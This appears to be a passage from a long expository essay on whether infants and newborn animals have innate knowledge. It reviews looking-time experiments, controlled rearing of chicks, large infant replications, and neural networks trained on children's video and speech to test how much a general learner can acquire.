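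Some of the clearest evidence for an unlearned ability comes from Eleanor Gibson's studies of depth perception, which Spelke takes as a model. Gibson built a platform with a small drop on one side and a large drop on the other, and covered both sides with glass the animals could not see. Rats that had lived in darkness avoided the deep side the first time they were in the light. Cats reared in darkness walked onto both sides at first, but began to avoid the deep side as their vision improved over a few days, even though every step they had taken there had been safe. Neither species could have learned to avoid the drop by falling. However, seeing a drop and avoiding it is simpler than keeping track of something out of sight.

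Core knowledge also has gaps. Fei Xu and Susan Carey showed ten-month-olds a toy duck and a child's shoe that appeared alternately from opposite sides of one screen, never both at once. When the researchers removed the screen, the infants showed no sign of expecting two objects rather than one, even though they had noticed that the duck and the shoe looked different. In a similar experiment with two screens and a visible gap between them, infants did expect two objects, since a single object would have had to cross the gap. So the innate content that Spelke proposes covers where objects are and how they move, but children still have to learn what kinds of objects there are.

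### What looking time can show

Most of the evidence on infants comes from measuring how long they look at things. In one common design, a researcher repeats an event until the infant loses interest, then shows two new events and times how long the infant looks at each. Philip Kellman and Spelke used this method to test whether four-month-olds see a partly hidden rod as a single object. The infants watched a rod whose middle was behind a block. The researchers then removed the block and showed them either a whole rod or two short pieces with a gap between them. An infant who had assumed the rod was whole should find the two pieces a bigger change and look at them longer.

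The infants saw the rod as whole only if its two visible ends had moved back and forth together. If the rod had stayed still, they looked equally long at both displays, as if they had no expectation about whether it was whole or broken. Adults also use the alignment of the ends, so the infants' perception differed from that of adults. In another experiment, newborns also saw a moving rod as whole, but only when it moved in rapid jumps.

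In a related design, called violation of expectation, researchers show infants something that should be impossible. Psychologists have used it for more than 35 years (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024, *The violation-of-expectation paradigm*). In a standard example given by Stahl and Kibbe (2022), an object moves behind a screen that also hides a solid barrier. Infants look longer if the object appears to have passed through the barrier than if the barrier stopped it. Researchers infer that the infants expected solid things to block each other.

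That inference requires assumptions about why infants look longer at one event than another. A difference in looking time shows only that they can tell the two events apart. They might look longer because they are surprised, interested or confused, or because they like one event better. *Should infant psychology rely on the violation-of-expectation method?* (Paulus, 2022) argues that the method depends on too many doubtful assumptions to support solid conclusions, and that psychologists should stop relying on it.

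One problem is that impossible events often differ from possible ones in how new they look. *Infant cognition* (2009) recommends designs that vary novelty and plausibility separately. Suppose an infant has repeatedly seen a ball stop at a far wall, and a researcher then puts a barrier in the ball's path. The ball at the far wall is now an impossible outcome that looks familiar, while the ball resting against the barrier is a possible outcome that looks new. An infant who just prefers new sights should look longer at the possible outcome. This design isn't decisive, though, because infants sometimes prefer familiar sights, and psychologists do not fully understand when infants switch between the two preferences.

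In studies of number, researchers have treated longer looking at either a match or a mismatch as evidence of knowledge. In one study, newborns heard sequences of 4 or 12 syllables while looking at pictures of 4 or 12 objects, and they looked longer when the numbers matched. In another, older infants saw ten objects go behind a screen and five come out, and they looked longer when the screen rose to reveal ten objects rather than the correct five. Both interpretations are reasonable, but a researcher who would accept either result, and doesn't commit to one beforehand, is twice as likely to find evidence of knowledge by chance.

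The newborn result would be hard to explain by learning, since the infants had little time to discover that sights and sounds can match in number. Their ability was crude, and they failed when the numbers were 4 and 8. Spelke thinks it is hard to establish whether this sense of number is innate.

Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2025) tested the novelty explanation on a larger scale by combining 76 published and unpublished studies of how infants reason about objects and people, with 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. They compared how long infants looked at unexpected events with how long the same groups looked at visually new ones. If infants look at impossible events only because they are new, the same factors should predict both. OneNeuro (2024), a Johns Hopkins research programme, reports that they did not. Age best predicted how long infants looked at unexpected events, while how quickly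 they had become bored earlier in the experiment best predicted how long they looked at new sights.

This is good evidence that infants respond to something besides novelty, and including unpublished studies makes it less likely that the researchers saw only the successes. It is much weaker evidence that the expectation is innate, because the youngest infants had already been awake for about 4 million seconds and the oldest for about 14 million. The influence of age fits either learning or a brain maturing on a genetic schedule.

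Researchers also disagree about whether the results show knowledge in the usual sense. In *Core Perception*, Bai, Hafri and colleagues (2025) point out that adult vision also quickly and automatically represents objects as solid and persistent. They conclude that many results that look like infant reasoning are better explained as sophisticated perception. This matters less for sample efficiency than for theories of thought. If an infant's visual system treats a toy behind a cushion as still present, the infant doesn't have to learn that it is, whether we call this knowledge or perception. But if the perceptual explanation is right, engineers who want the same advantage should build a better visual system instead of a list of facts about objects.

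### Imprinting and controlled rearing

A researcher could rule out learning by controlling everything an animal experiences from birth or hatching, which is called controlled rearing. Nobody can ethically do this to a human infant. It is also difficult with monkeys, rats and pigeons, because their young need a parent, and seeing the parent move, turn and go behind things gives them experience with objects. Chicks don't need parental care and can walk soon after hatching. *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* (Wood and Wood, 2015) therefore recommends them for studying vision at its beginning.

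Chicks are also useful to study because they imprint. A chick becomes strongly attached to an object it sees soon after hatching, normally its mother, and tries to stay near it. The drive to seek company is innate, but the chick has to learn what its companion looks like. It does so during a critical period, a stage early in life when experience has a lasting effect. A chick will imprint on a shape on a computer monitor, so researchers can hide the shape and see where the chick goes, without first training it to search. After the critical period, they can repeat the test more than a hundred times without much changing the chick's idea of its companion.

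Wood and Wood used imprinting to study object recognition. For a week, ten chicks saw one object in just three views, each turned 15 degrees from the next. The chicks then had to choose between that object, usually seen from unfamiliar angles, and a different object seen from the familiar angle. They spent more time near the imprinted object in 59% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. The result shows that the chicks needed little variety in what they saw, but not that they needed little experience, because they saw the same three views over and over for a week.

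### Chicks that had never seen an object hidden

Wood, Ullman, Spelke and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, used the same approach to study object permanence, the expectation that an object continues to exist when it is out of sight. They hatched chicks in darkness and wore night-vision goggles to carry them to individual chambers. The chambers contained no solid objects, and the food was grain because a heap of grain doesn't keep its shape as an object does. Monitors on two opposite walls showed a virtual room.

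In the first experiment, eight chicks spent four days with a red, three-lobed object that moved around the virtual room, with nothing for it to go behind. From the fifth day, the researchers tested whether the chicks would look for the object when it disappeared. Each test began when a chick walked over to the object. Two screens then rose from the virtual floor, one on each side. In the simpler version, the object moved behind one of the screens. In the harder version, a screen slid in front of the object and returned to its place, taking the object with it. The object stayed hidden for two minutes while a camera tracked the chick.

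In both versions, the chicks spent more time near the screen that hid the object. Their preference was strong in the first minute and weak in the second, so they seem to have remembered the location for at least a minute.

The second experiment tested whether contrary experience could remove the expectation. Eight new chicks spent their first four days watching an object go behind one of two screens and come back into view up to 20 seconds later. For four chicks, the object always reappeared from behind the same screen, and for the other four, it always reappeared from behind the opposite one, as if it had teleported. Both patterns were equally predictable. Each chick saw thousands of these events, and the second group never saw a normal one. The screens stayed up during the tests, so the chicks got no further information about where the object was.

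If the four chicks from the unnatural world had learned its rule, they should have waited at the opposite screen. Instead, all four favoured the screen where the object had vanished, as did the four from the natural world.

| Test | Chicks | Effect size over two minutes | Effect size in first minute | Chicks with a significant preference in first minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object moves behind a screen | 8 | 2.31 | 2.93 | 8 |
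| Screen carries the object away | 8 | 1.45 | 1.37 | 7 |
| Reared in natural world | 4 | 2.29 | 5.59 | 4 |
| Reared in unnatural world | 4 | 2.00 | 2.48 | 4 |

The effect size here is Cohen's d, which is the chicks' average preference for the screen hiding the object divided by how much that preference varied between chicks. In the second experiment, the preference measured was for the screen where the object had vanished. Psychologists usually call 0.8 a large effect. These values are so high partly because the chicks completed a mean of more than 1,300 trials each, which averaged out most of the random variation in their behaviour. These particular chicks therefore very likely behaved as Wood and colleagues report.

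The samples are too small to show precisely how strong the effect is in chicks generally. For the unnatural world, the 95% confidence interval around the average preference runs from about 0.4 to 3.6 in the same units. With four chicks in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between the two worlds. The unnatural world may therefore have weakened the chicks' expectation, though it clearly did not reverse it.

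Simpler rules could also explain much of the behaviour. A chick that goes to the last place it saw its companion would pass the easier test in the first experiment and choose the same screen in both worlds of the second. That rule fails when a screen carries the object away, because the chick last saw the object in the middle of the room. But only one screen moves in that test, so a chick that followed the moving screen would also end up in the right place. Wood and colleagues are careful to write that the chicks behaved "as if" object permanence were true.

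The chicks may have had a chance to learn this, because they had seen an object for four days before the first test. They had never seen one object go behind another, but when a chick turned its head away and back, the object was usually still there. A general learning algorithm might learn something from that, and one way to test this is to train a neural network on the same visual input. The second experiment is harder to explain by learning, because what the chicks did went against their experience with screens.

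Still, experience affects the ability. In earlier controlled-rearing work that Wood and colleagues cite, chicks that watched an object visibly jump from place to place later did worse at finding hidden objects. Jumps behind a screen did not disrupt the expectation in this way. This difference counts against the view that genes supply finished knowledge. It suggests that the chick's visual system needs normal motion to develop properly, or that the chick learns from what it sees and ignores what it can only infer.

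Zador's argument from natural selection is a reason to be cautious about applying these results to people. A chick has to follow its mother almost immediately, so it would benefit from hatching with this ability, whereas a human baby can't follow anyone for months. Wood and Wood argue that birds and mammals process vision with similar neural circuits, but Wood and colleagues leave open whether animals that mature slowly and learn more flexibly have equally rigid expectations.

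### How a brain could train before it sees

An ability present when an animal first opens its eyes may still have been learned. Before birth or hatching, waves of spontaneous activity sweep across the retina without any light. Each wave is a compact patch of active cells that moves along a connected path. In these respects it resembles an object moving across the visual field, so the developing visual system receives something like training data before the animal sees anything.

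The brain also has a learning rule that could make use of the waves. Under spike-timing-dependent plasticity, the connection from one neuron to another gets stronger if the first regularly fires just before the second. When a wave travels across the retina, neighbouring cells fire one after another, so the rule connects them in a way that favours continuous motion. Wood and colleagues cite computer simulations in which networks that combined waves with this rule organised themselves and became better prepared for visual tasks. If a critical period then slowed or stopped further learning, the expectation of continuous motion could persist even after exposure to thousands of teleporting objects.

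Spelke makes a similar suggestion. She cites recordings from mice showing that, before the animals have any visual experience, their retinas produce patterns like those an animal sees as it moves forward. This activity may prepare the mice to judge depth and motion. She proposes that other spontaneous activity might simulate solid objects that move and collide, though she presents this as a guess.

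The proposal would help answer an objection from Moore and Lewkowicz (2024), who argue in *How do babies come to know what babies know?* that Spelke treats core knowledge as a product of evolution without explaining how it develops in an individual. Waves and a learning rule would explain that development. Like wiring rules generally, they would also take little space to specify in a genome.

Whether the outcome counts as innate depends on the definition. Marcus's definition, "acquired independently of learning", would exclude it. But the information would come from circuits the genes built, and the chick would have the ability before it saw anything. In the accounting formula, the outcome would raise P, the information a learner starts with, just as directly specified knowledge would.

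This mechanism is plausible but has not yet been shown to be the cause. Wood and colleagues did not alter the waves in their chicks, which would be the obvious way to test it. They suggest that AI researchers could also try the idea by training a neural network on internally generated patterns in a "prenatal" phase, before it receives any images.

### Do babies prefer helpers?

Claims about social knowledge have a worse record. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported that infants under a year old judge strangers by how they treat others. The infants watched a character try and fail to climb a hill. A second character pushed it up, and a third pushed it down. Given a choice between those two, the infants preferred the helper. The finding started a line of research into whether people are born with the beginnings of a moral sense.

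Other laboratories had difficulty repeating it. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) ran a version with detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of 32 infants reached for the helper. In *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015) had already failed twice to repeat a related experiment by Hamlin and Wynn, in which a puppet struggled to open a box and 75% of nine-month-olds chose the helper.

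ManyBabies, a consortium of more than 800 researchers who run the same infant experiment in many laboratories, then organised a much larger test, reported in *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025). Researchers in 37 laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months and included 567 in the analysis. Some infants saw the original hill scene. Others saw a version in which the characters pushed an inanimate object up or down, to check whether babies simply like upward movement.

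In the social version, 49.34% of infants chose the helper. In the other version, 55.85% chose the character that pushed upwards. Neither figure differed significantly from chance or from the other. If about half the 567 infants saw the social version, the margin of error is roughly six percentage points, so a preference as strong as the 75% in the box experiment would have been obvious.

The researchers conclude that the preference in the hill scene is weaker than earlier studies suggested, appears later, or does not exist. They do not conclude that infants are indifferent to how people treat each other. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), who include Hamlin, add in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* that they can't tell whether the problem was the idea, the particular experiment, or something else, such as the effects of the COVID-19 pandemic on the infants. The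 exclusion of 44% of the infants tested also shows how hard it is to get a usable choice from a baby.

*Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, a more recent study, used a different method and found that infants looked more at the helper in a scene involving a ball. The paper suggests that this scene may produce a larger effect than the hill scene, and that looking may be a more sensitive measure than reaching. Both suggestions are reasonable, but the result doesn't show that the preference is innate, because eleven-month-olds have been awake for about 13 million seconds and have spent much of that time with people who help.

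### Which other infant findings survive large replications?

The first ManyBabies project had a clearer result. Adults in most cultures speak to babies in a high-pitched, melodic way, and 67 laboratories tested whether infants prefer this to speech between adults. On average they did, though the strength of the preference varied a great deal and infants in a few laboratories showed the opposite. The preference need not be innate, because babies hear this kind of speech from birth. The recordings were in North American English, and infants growing up with that language showed a stronger preference, which suggests that experience contributes at least part of it.

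The consortium's next three projects, including the one on helpers, produced null results or the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Another of the three tested whether infants notice abstract patterns, which might help them learn grammar. McMillan and colleagues conclude that large samples solve only some of the problems of infant research. A study of thousands of babies can establish that a group has a preference, but the same baby may respond differently on another day. Researchers found no relationship between an early preference for baby talk and later vocabulary size, but the measure was too inconsistent for them to tell what this meant.

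None of these projects tested whether infants expect hidden objects to persist. The evidence that they do still comes from many small studies, and from chicks. The expectation appears in several species and with several methods, including search, so it would be wrong to assume that this finding will fail as the helper preference did. But no infant finding of this kind has yet passed as demanding a test.

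### Newborn imitation

The psychologists Meltzoff and Moore reported in 1977 that newborns imitate adults' facial gestures. In the best-known example, an adult sticks out their tongue and the baby does the same. If this is imitation, it would be remarkable evidence for innate knowledge, because newborns have never seen their own faces and could hardly have learned that the tongue they see in someone else's mouth corresponds to the one they feel in their own.

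Researchers disagree about whether newborn imitation is real. In 2016, Oostenbroek and colleagues tested the same infants repeatedly over time and argued that the results challenged its existence. Meltzoff and colleagues re-examined that study in 2018 and argued that it contained evidence for imitation of tongue protrusion. Spelke cites both papers. Byrnes notes that two widely respected books, *The Scientist in the Crib* and *The Origin of Concepts*, present newborn imitation as established, and says this has made him wary of newborn experiments in general.

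The main alternative to imitation is that newborns stick out their tongues at anything that interests them, as a way of exploring with the mouth. Flashing lights and bursts of music also make them do it. An adult's tongue interests them too, so their response looks like a copy. To rule out this explanation, researchers have to show that newborns stick out their tongues more at a tongue than at equally interesting sights, and preferably that they also match a different gesture. If the exploration account is right, the behaviour may still be innate, but it would be closer to a reflex than to knowledge of how another person's face corresponds to one's own.

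## How much can a general learning algorithm get from a child's own experience?

Experiments on newborns can show that an ability appears early, but they rarely show whether the animal could have learned it in the time available. To investigate that, researchers start a neural network with random connection strengths, give it the same input that a child or animal received, and measure what it can do afterwards.

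If the network acquires the ability, the input contained enough information for a learner with no innate knowledge of the subject to learn it. The knowledge may still be innate in the child or animal, because evolution can build in things that experience would also have taught. If the network fails, the algorithm or the data was inadequate. This does not prove that the ability is innate, because a better algorithm might succeed on the same recordings.

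Such a network still has innate learning machinery, and researchers often add more structure when they decide how to get an answer out of it.

### Raising a network like a chick

Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran this test on object recognition in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*. They started from an earlier experiment in which one of them, Justin Wood, hatched 35 chicks in darkness and raised each alone in a white chamber. For a week, each chick saw a single virtual object on a monitor, turning back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week, Wood showed that object on one wall and an unfamiliar one on the opposite wall, from 12 ranges of viewpoint, 11 of them new. The chicks recognised their object from the new angles, even when the unfamiliar object was closer, pixel by pixel, to what they had seen.

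To give networks similar visual experience, the researchers built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine. A virtual agent moved around it, turned its head, and recorded small images of what it saw. The researchers then trained networks with random initial connections on 10,000 of these images, using five algorithms that don't need labels. One of them, SimCLR, makes altered copies of each image, for example by blurring it or changing its colours, and trains the network to give copies of the same image similar representations and different images different ones.

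A chick shows that it recognises an object by walking to it. These networks could not do that, so the researchers froze each trained network and added a simple classifier that used its output. They trained the classifier on labelled images of both objects from 11 of the viewpoint ranges, then tested whether it could tell the objects apart in the twelfth. The five algorithms scored between 68.5% and 82.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

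Those scores don't measure learning by themselves, because some networks did well before any training:

| Network | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| 4 convolutional layers, learning from time | 52.5% | 77.2% |
| 10 convolutional layers, SimCLR | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| 34 convolutional layers, SimCLR | 76.1% | 80.3% |

Most of the largest network's score came from its architecture and the classifier. The smallest network started near chance, so its score is the best evidence that the networks learned something from the images themselves.

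That network also replaced altered copies with a more natural learning rule, which treated images within a window of three frames (about 300 milliseconds) as views of the same thing. The rule works because what an animal sees now is usually what it saw a moment ago. Chicks seem to depend on this regularity too, since they recognise an object poorly if it moved too quickly or jerkily while they were learning it. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2023) had already reported that transformers, a more general kind of network with no built-in preference for neighbouring pixels, also learned the task with this rule.

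The classifier's labels make the comparison with chicks less direct, because the chicks received no labels and had not seen the second object before the tests. In a further test without labels, the researchers gave each network a component that learned to reconstruct images from the rearing period only. A network that had learned what its object looked like should reconstruct new views of that object more accurately than views of the unfamiliar one. The convolutional network and three of the four transformers did so.

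The same viewpoints were also hard for both chicks and networks. The researchers correlated each network's scores across the 12 viewpoint ranges with the chicks' average scores. Nearly all the networks that used time as a learning signal correlated with that average at least as strongly as a typical individual chick did.

Wood originally concluded from the chicks' speed that newborn brains contain machinery for recognising objects from any angle. He and his colleagues now argue that general machinery for learning from how images change over time is enough. This revision is reasonable, because an animal that moves its head gets thousands of different views of a single object. One object in an empty room therefore offers more to learn from than the case for more specific machinery assumed. At ten images a second, a chick that sleeps half the time sees about 3 million images in its first week,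 while none of these networks received more than 80,000. Networks trained on video from adults' everyday lives did about as well on the task as those trained in the virtual chamber, so a variety of objects was not essential.

A good model of an animal's learning should fail where the animal fails, as well as succeed where it succeeds. Chicks that grow up with line drawings instead of normal objects don't learn to recognise objects. A later study, *Common visual learning constraints in transformers and newborn brains*, reports that transformers failed in the same way, but convolutional networks learned from the drawings as well. Judging by success alone would make the convolutional networks look like the better model of a chick, even though they learned something that chicks cannot.

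The virtual agent's images only approximated what real chicks saw, and the networks did not control where the agent went. The results also don't explain why chicks look for hidden objects, because recognising an object from a new angle doesn't require remembering where it went.

### BabyZWM: predicting the rest of a frame

Children's homes are much more cluttered than a white chamber. Networks trained on video from cameras worn on children's heads have usually done worse than networks trained on internet pictures. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) reports that a network called BabyZWM overcomes much of this disadvantage in seeing motion, depth and objects. "Zero-shot" means the network performs these tasks without training on examples of them.

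BabyZWM trains on pairs of video frames taken between 150 and 450 milliseconds apart. A program divides each frame into 1,024 small square patches. The network receives the whole first frame and a random 10% of the patches from the second, and has to predict the rest of the second frame. Training minimises the average of

‖f₂ − Ψ(f₁, m(f₂))‖²

where f₁ and f₂ are the two frames, m hides 90% of the second frame's patches, and Ψ is the network's prediction. The expression measures how far the predicted pixels are from the real ones.

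Suppose someone slides a mug to the left. The first frame shows what the mug looks like but not where it is going. A few visible patches of the second frame show where parts of the mug have ended up. To predict the rest of the second frame well, the network has to take appearance from the first frame and movement from those patches. When the researchers showed a trained network just 1% of the second frame's patches, its error on patches it never saw was 65% lower than when it saw none. With 10%, the error was 90% lower.

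After training, the network can only predict pixels. To find out what it has learned about a scene, Aw and colleagues change its input slightly, let it predict again, and compare the two predictions.

To track motion, they add a white dot at a point in the first frame. The dot's position in the predicted second frame shows where that point has moved. To judge depth, they apply the same procedure to two pictures taken at the same moment from slightly different positions, like the views from a person's two eyes. Nearby points shift more between the pictures than distant ones. To find an object, they move a single patch of it and let the network predict the rest of the scene. Whatever moves with the patch belongs to the same object. They also keep the corners of the picture unchanged so that the network doesn't treat the shift as camera movement.

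In a test of simple physics, the network is shown where a hand has moved and predicts what happens to the objects the hand touches. For example, if the hand pushes one object into another, the second should move.

### What BabyZWM learned

The main training set contained 868 hours of video from 34 children, about three months of waking experience. The table shows results for the smaller of two versions of the network, which has 170 million parameters. It also includes results for the same network trained on about 7,000 hours of more varied video, and for a leading system that learned the task from labelled examples.

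| Task | BabyZWM | Same network, varied video | System trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking points between two frames | 61.6% | 71.3% | 62.5% |
| Judging which of two points is farther away | 94.2% | 98.1% | 100% |
| Outlining objects (overlap with the correct outline, from 0 to 1) | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Predicting the effects of a moving hand | 94% | 98% | None available |

The network did almost as well when it trained on 132 hours of video recorded from one child between 9 and 30 months old. It also did about as well when it went through that child's recordings only once, in chronological order, with clips shuffled within each day or shorter period. A single chronological pass is closer to how a child experiences the world than the usual repeated passes through the data in random order.

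The hand-prediction test is easy, because a prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the real outcome than to the starting picture. The depth test is small, with at most 164 image pairs. Aw and colleagues compared BabyZWM mainly with other software, because researchers have few matching measurements from children.

Still, the result shows how much the choice of algorithm matters. V-JEPA2, another network that learns by predicting hidden parts of video, scored 96% on the physics test after its usual training on a large collection of videos, but only 37% when Aw and colleagues trained it on the same 868 hours as BabyZWM. BabyZWM's success shows that children's visual experience is rich enough to teach the physics of at least the simple events in this test, though a researcher who had tried only V-JEPA2 might have concluded otherwise.

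Aw and colleagues then varied two parts of the method to find out what made the difference. They trained some networks with symmetric masking, which hides the same share of both frames instead of showing the first in full. They also tried reading out answers by feature matching, which searches for the patches whose internal representations are most alike and needs no altered input.

| Hidden in first and second frame | Readout | Motion | Depth | Objects |
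|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% and 90% (BabyZWM) | Small changes | 61.6% | 94.2% | 0.50 |
| 0% and 90% (BabyZWM) | Feature matching | 52.6% | 87.2% | 0.42 |
| 90% and 90% | Small changes | 54.2% | 71.8% | 0.48 |
| 90% and 90% | Feature matching | 34.4% | 69.5% | 0.38 |
| 45% and 45% | Small changes | 48.2% | 73.8% | 0.21 |
| 45% and 45% | Feature matching | 12.7% | 54.3% | 0.16 |

BabyZWM's own combination of masking and readout gave the best result on every task. The choice of masking greatly affected depth results but barely affected object outlining, where hiding 90% of both frames scored 0.48, compared with 0.50 for BabyZWM's masking. The readout affected object outlining more than this choice of masking did.

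### Are the readouts innate knowledge?

Aw and colleagues call their position "architectural nativism". They treat the architecture, learning rule and readout procedures as innate, and everything the network represents about the world as learned. They argue that this challenges theories in which infants start with extensive knowledge about objects.

But people wrote BabyZWM's readouts by hand, and the object readout includes a good deal of knowledge. It treats things that move together as one object, which is close to the principle that Spelke and Kellman found in four-month-olds who watched a partly hidden rod. The programmers also chose how far to move each patch, in how many directions, and how much movement counts. BabyZWM learned which parts of a scene would move together, but the programmers supplied the rule that those parts make up an object.

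Aw and colleagues acknowledge that the readouts are built in, but reply that every model needs some instruction about which task to perform and that feature matching also relies on hand-chosen steps. They suggest that evolution may have hardwired similar readouts in the brain, and that such short procedures would easily fit in a genome. Future versions might learn the readouts instead.

This is a fair reply to the charge that BabyZWM had an unfair advantage over other networks. But it also means the experiment can't show that a child needs no innate knowledge of objects. It suggests that such knowledge could be very brief, with the rest learned from experience. A nativist could accept that, since core knowledge was supposed to include a rule for finding objects.

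Aw and colleagues also did not test BabyZWM for object permanence, the test that matters most to nativists. The network processes only two frames at a time, so it has no memory for tracking a hidden object. Aw and colleagues argue that the usual tests of object permanence mainly measure working memory, and they plan to extend the network to longer videos. They used only 12 scenes to check whether the network predicts that heavy objects will resist a push, and they did not measure the results. The network also learned nothing about the names of things.

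Another limitation is that the recordings start at about five months, when infants already sit in different places, handle things and see far more sharply than newborns do. Three months of this video therefore differs from the first three months of life, so BabyZWM does not show that a four-month-old could have learned to see objects from what it had seen.

### Learning words from what a child sees and hears

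To work out what words mean, a learner needs to connect what it sees with what it hears. One proposal is cross-situational learning, in which a child keeps track of which objects tend to be present when people use a word. The first time a child hears "ball", it could refer to anything in the room, but over many uses of the word, a ball will be present more often than any other object.

In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on about 60 hours of video from one child. The network was trained to give a video frame and the words spoken at that moment similar representations, and mismatched frames and words different ones. It learned to match words with pictures, including pictures of objects it had never seen. According to Frank and colleagues, a follow-up with two more children gave similar results, but accuracy varied between the children.

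Frank and colleagues extended the method to 2,441 hours of BabyView recordings from 48 children. They separated learning to see from learning what words refer to, which Vong's design had combined. Each of their models used a vision network that was already trained and kept fixed, so the model had to learn only the connections between that network's output and the words. In the test, the model received a word such as "ball" and had to choose the matching picture from four.

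With the largest vision network trained on internet pictures, the model chose correctly in 81.6% of trials, where chance was 25%. With vision networks trained only on the children's own video, it did better than chance but far worse than with internet-trained vision, at every amount of data. The gap remained when the researchers tested the models on frames from children's cameras instead of stock photographs, which might have favoured internet-trained vision.

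Every vision network could sort the test photographs into categories almost perfectly, so the poor results are not simply due to child-trained networks being unable to tell objects apart. The model struggled when it had to pick out the relevant object in a messy room while somebody was talking. Models trained on data from a few children did about as well as models trained on the same amount of data from many.

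Accuracy did depend on whether the speech was about something visible. Frank and colleagues used Gemini, a Google model, to select the utterances that referred to an object in the frame, about 172,000 out of 1.69 million. A model trained only on this tenth of the data scored 88.8%, better than one trained on all of it. When they removed these utterances and trained on the rest, accuracy dropped sharply.

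In the accounting formula, the filter raises q, the share of experiences that are relevant. A child can't use this filter, because it relies on Gemini, which has already learned what the words mean. But a child can see where a speaker is looking or pointing, and innate biases towards faces and gestures might make these cues easier to use. Parents also differ in how much relevant speech they provide. In *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2025) estimated that 12.6% of utterances closely matched what the child could see, with some families at around 8% and others at 16%.

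Lin and colleagues found even weaker learning when they trained the vision and language parts entirely on 863 hours of BabyView. Their two models scored 50.5% and 53.6% on a test of words and grammar where guessing gives 50%. The same designs scored 61.9% and 66.5% when trained on captioned photographs. To find out whether speech that didn't match the video was responsible, the researchers randomly reassigned captions among the photographs. The better model's score fell gradually to 61.2% with three-quarters of the captions reassigned, then to 48.8% with all of them reassigned.

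That experiment shows that some matching is necessary, but suggests that mismatch only partly explains the model's poor results on children's video. The model did much better with a quarter of its captions still correct than it did on the video, where perhaps a tenth to a sixth of the speech matches the scene. Either learning drops sharply between those proportions, or other features of the video also hurt, such as blur, repetition and partly visible objects.

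### Do the word-learning results contradict BabyZWM?

BabyZWM learned to see well from video recorded from children's point of view, but Frank and colleagues found that visual networks trained on such video were poor for learning words. These findings are compatible because they concern different networks and tasks. Aw, Michael Frank and Daniel Yamins worked on both projects.

Frank and colleagues used DINOv3 for vision rather than BabyZWM. DINOv3 learns by giving similar representations to different views of the same still image, so it doesn't learn from motion. Aw and colleagues also tested a DINOv3 network trained on BabyView, with feature matching as the readout. It reached 34.9% on tracking points, far below BabyZWM's 61.6%. But it scored 0.48 on outlining objects, about the same as BabyZWM and matching internet-trained DINOv3 at that image size. So vision trained on a child's experience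 can be good enough for outlining objects but not for learning their names.

The tasks also supply different amounts of feedback. Every pair of frames gives BabyZWM feedback on its prediction, whereas most of what people say gives a word learner no information about the objects in view. Naming also requires categories. To learn "dog", a child has to group a terrier with a Great Dane, but a network can predict how both move without grouping them.

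The obvious next experiment, which neither paper reports, is to use BabyZWM's vision in Frank's word-learning model. If this closes the gap, the earlier problem was how DINOv3 learns from children's video. If it doesn't, either motion is the wrong basis for categories or children bring something else to word learning.

Frank and colleagues also compared how the models and children improve. The full dataset corresponds to about seven months of a child's life. After training on all of it, the best model knew most of the 60 test words, while one-year-olds, who have had more experience, know few of them. Children's vocabularies then grow very quickly in the second year, and their learning curve is much steeper than the models'.

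This makes it hard to say which learner is more efficient. The model is ahead at first, but only because it starts with vision trained on internet pictures, and it goes through the children's data 20 times. Babies may also understand words before their parents notice. But simply accumulating matches between words and objects doesn't produce the later acceleration. Frank and colleagues suggest that improvements in memory, attention, concepts and social understanding could all contribute. Some of these may come from learning and others from a brain that matures on a genetic schedule, and the model has no equivalent of either.

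### Learning grammar from a child's share of words

The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument in linguistics is one of the oldest arguments for innate knowledge. The sentences a child hears are consistent with an unlimited number of grammars, yet children who hear different sentences end up with the same complex rules. Chomsky concluded that children must start with constraints specific to language.

Language models can be used to test this, because most of them have no constraint designed for grammar. Since 2023, the BabyLM competition has asked entrants to train models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. At the earlier estimate of 14 million words a year, that is about nine months or seven years of listening. A common test uses pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model passes if it assigns a higher probability to the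 correct sentence.

In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) reviewed the winners of the first three rounds and several related studies. They conclude that models trained on realistic amounts of language generally don't match people on grammar. The models learn a substantial amount of grammar without having any built in, but their results don't show that a child could learn all of it that way.

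The winning 2025 entry trained on 10 million words learned by filling in missing words. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) describes how the entry changed which words it hid as training went on, and Bazin and colleagues explain that it hid easily guessed words less often. This method uses a small amount of text efficiently, but it is less convincing as a model of a child because the network can look at words on both sides of a gap, while a listener has to understand a sentence as it arrives. Bazin and colleagues also object that, unlike children, such models don't learn to produce sentences.

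The limit on words is fairly loose because models can train on the same text repeatedly. The first two rounds allowed any number of passes over the data, and the organisers argued that people also return to experiences in memory. Since 2025 the limit has been ten passes, which still lets a model see a billion words in the larger category. The rules also set no limit on computation. A child doesn't hear every sentence ten times in identical form, although nobody knows how often the brain replays what it has heard.

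The text also differs from a child's experience. Speech to children made up about a tenth of the training data for the second round's winner, and the third round's winner with 10 million words used none. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) cites experiments in English, French and German in which speech to children did not consistently help models learn grammar. Giving models simple sentences before complex ones hasn't consistently helped either. Models did benefit from training orders based on what influenced their own predictions, but a child's life may have no equivalent.

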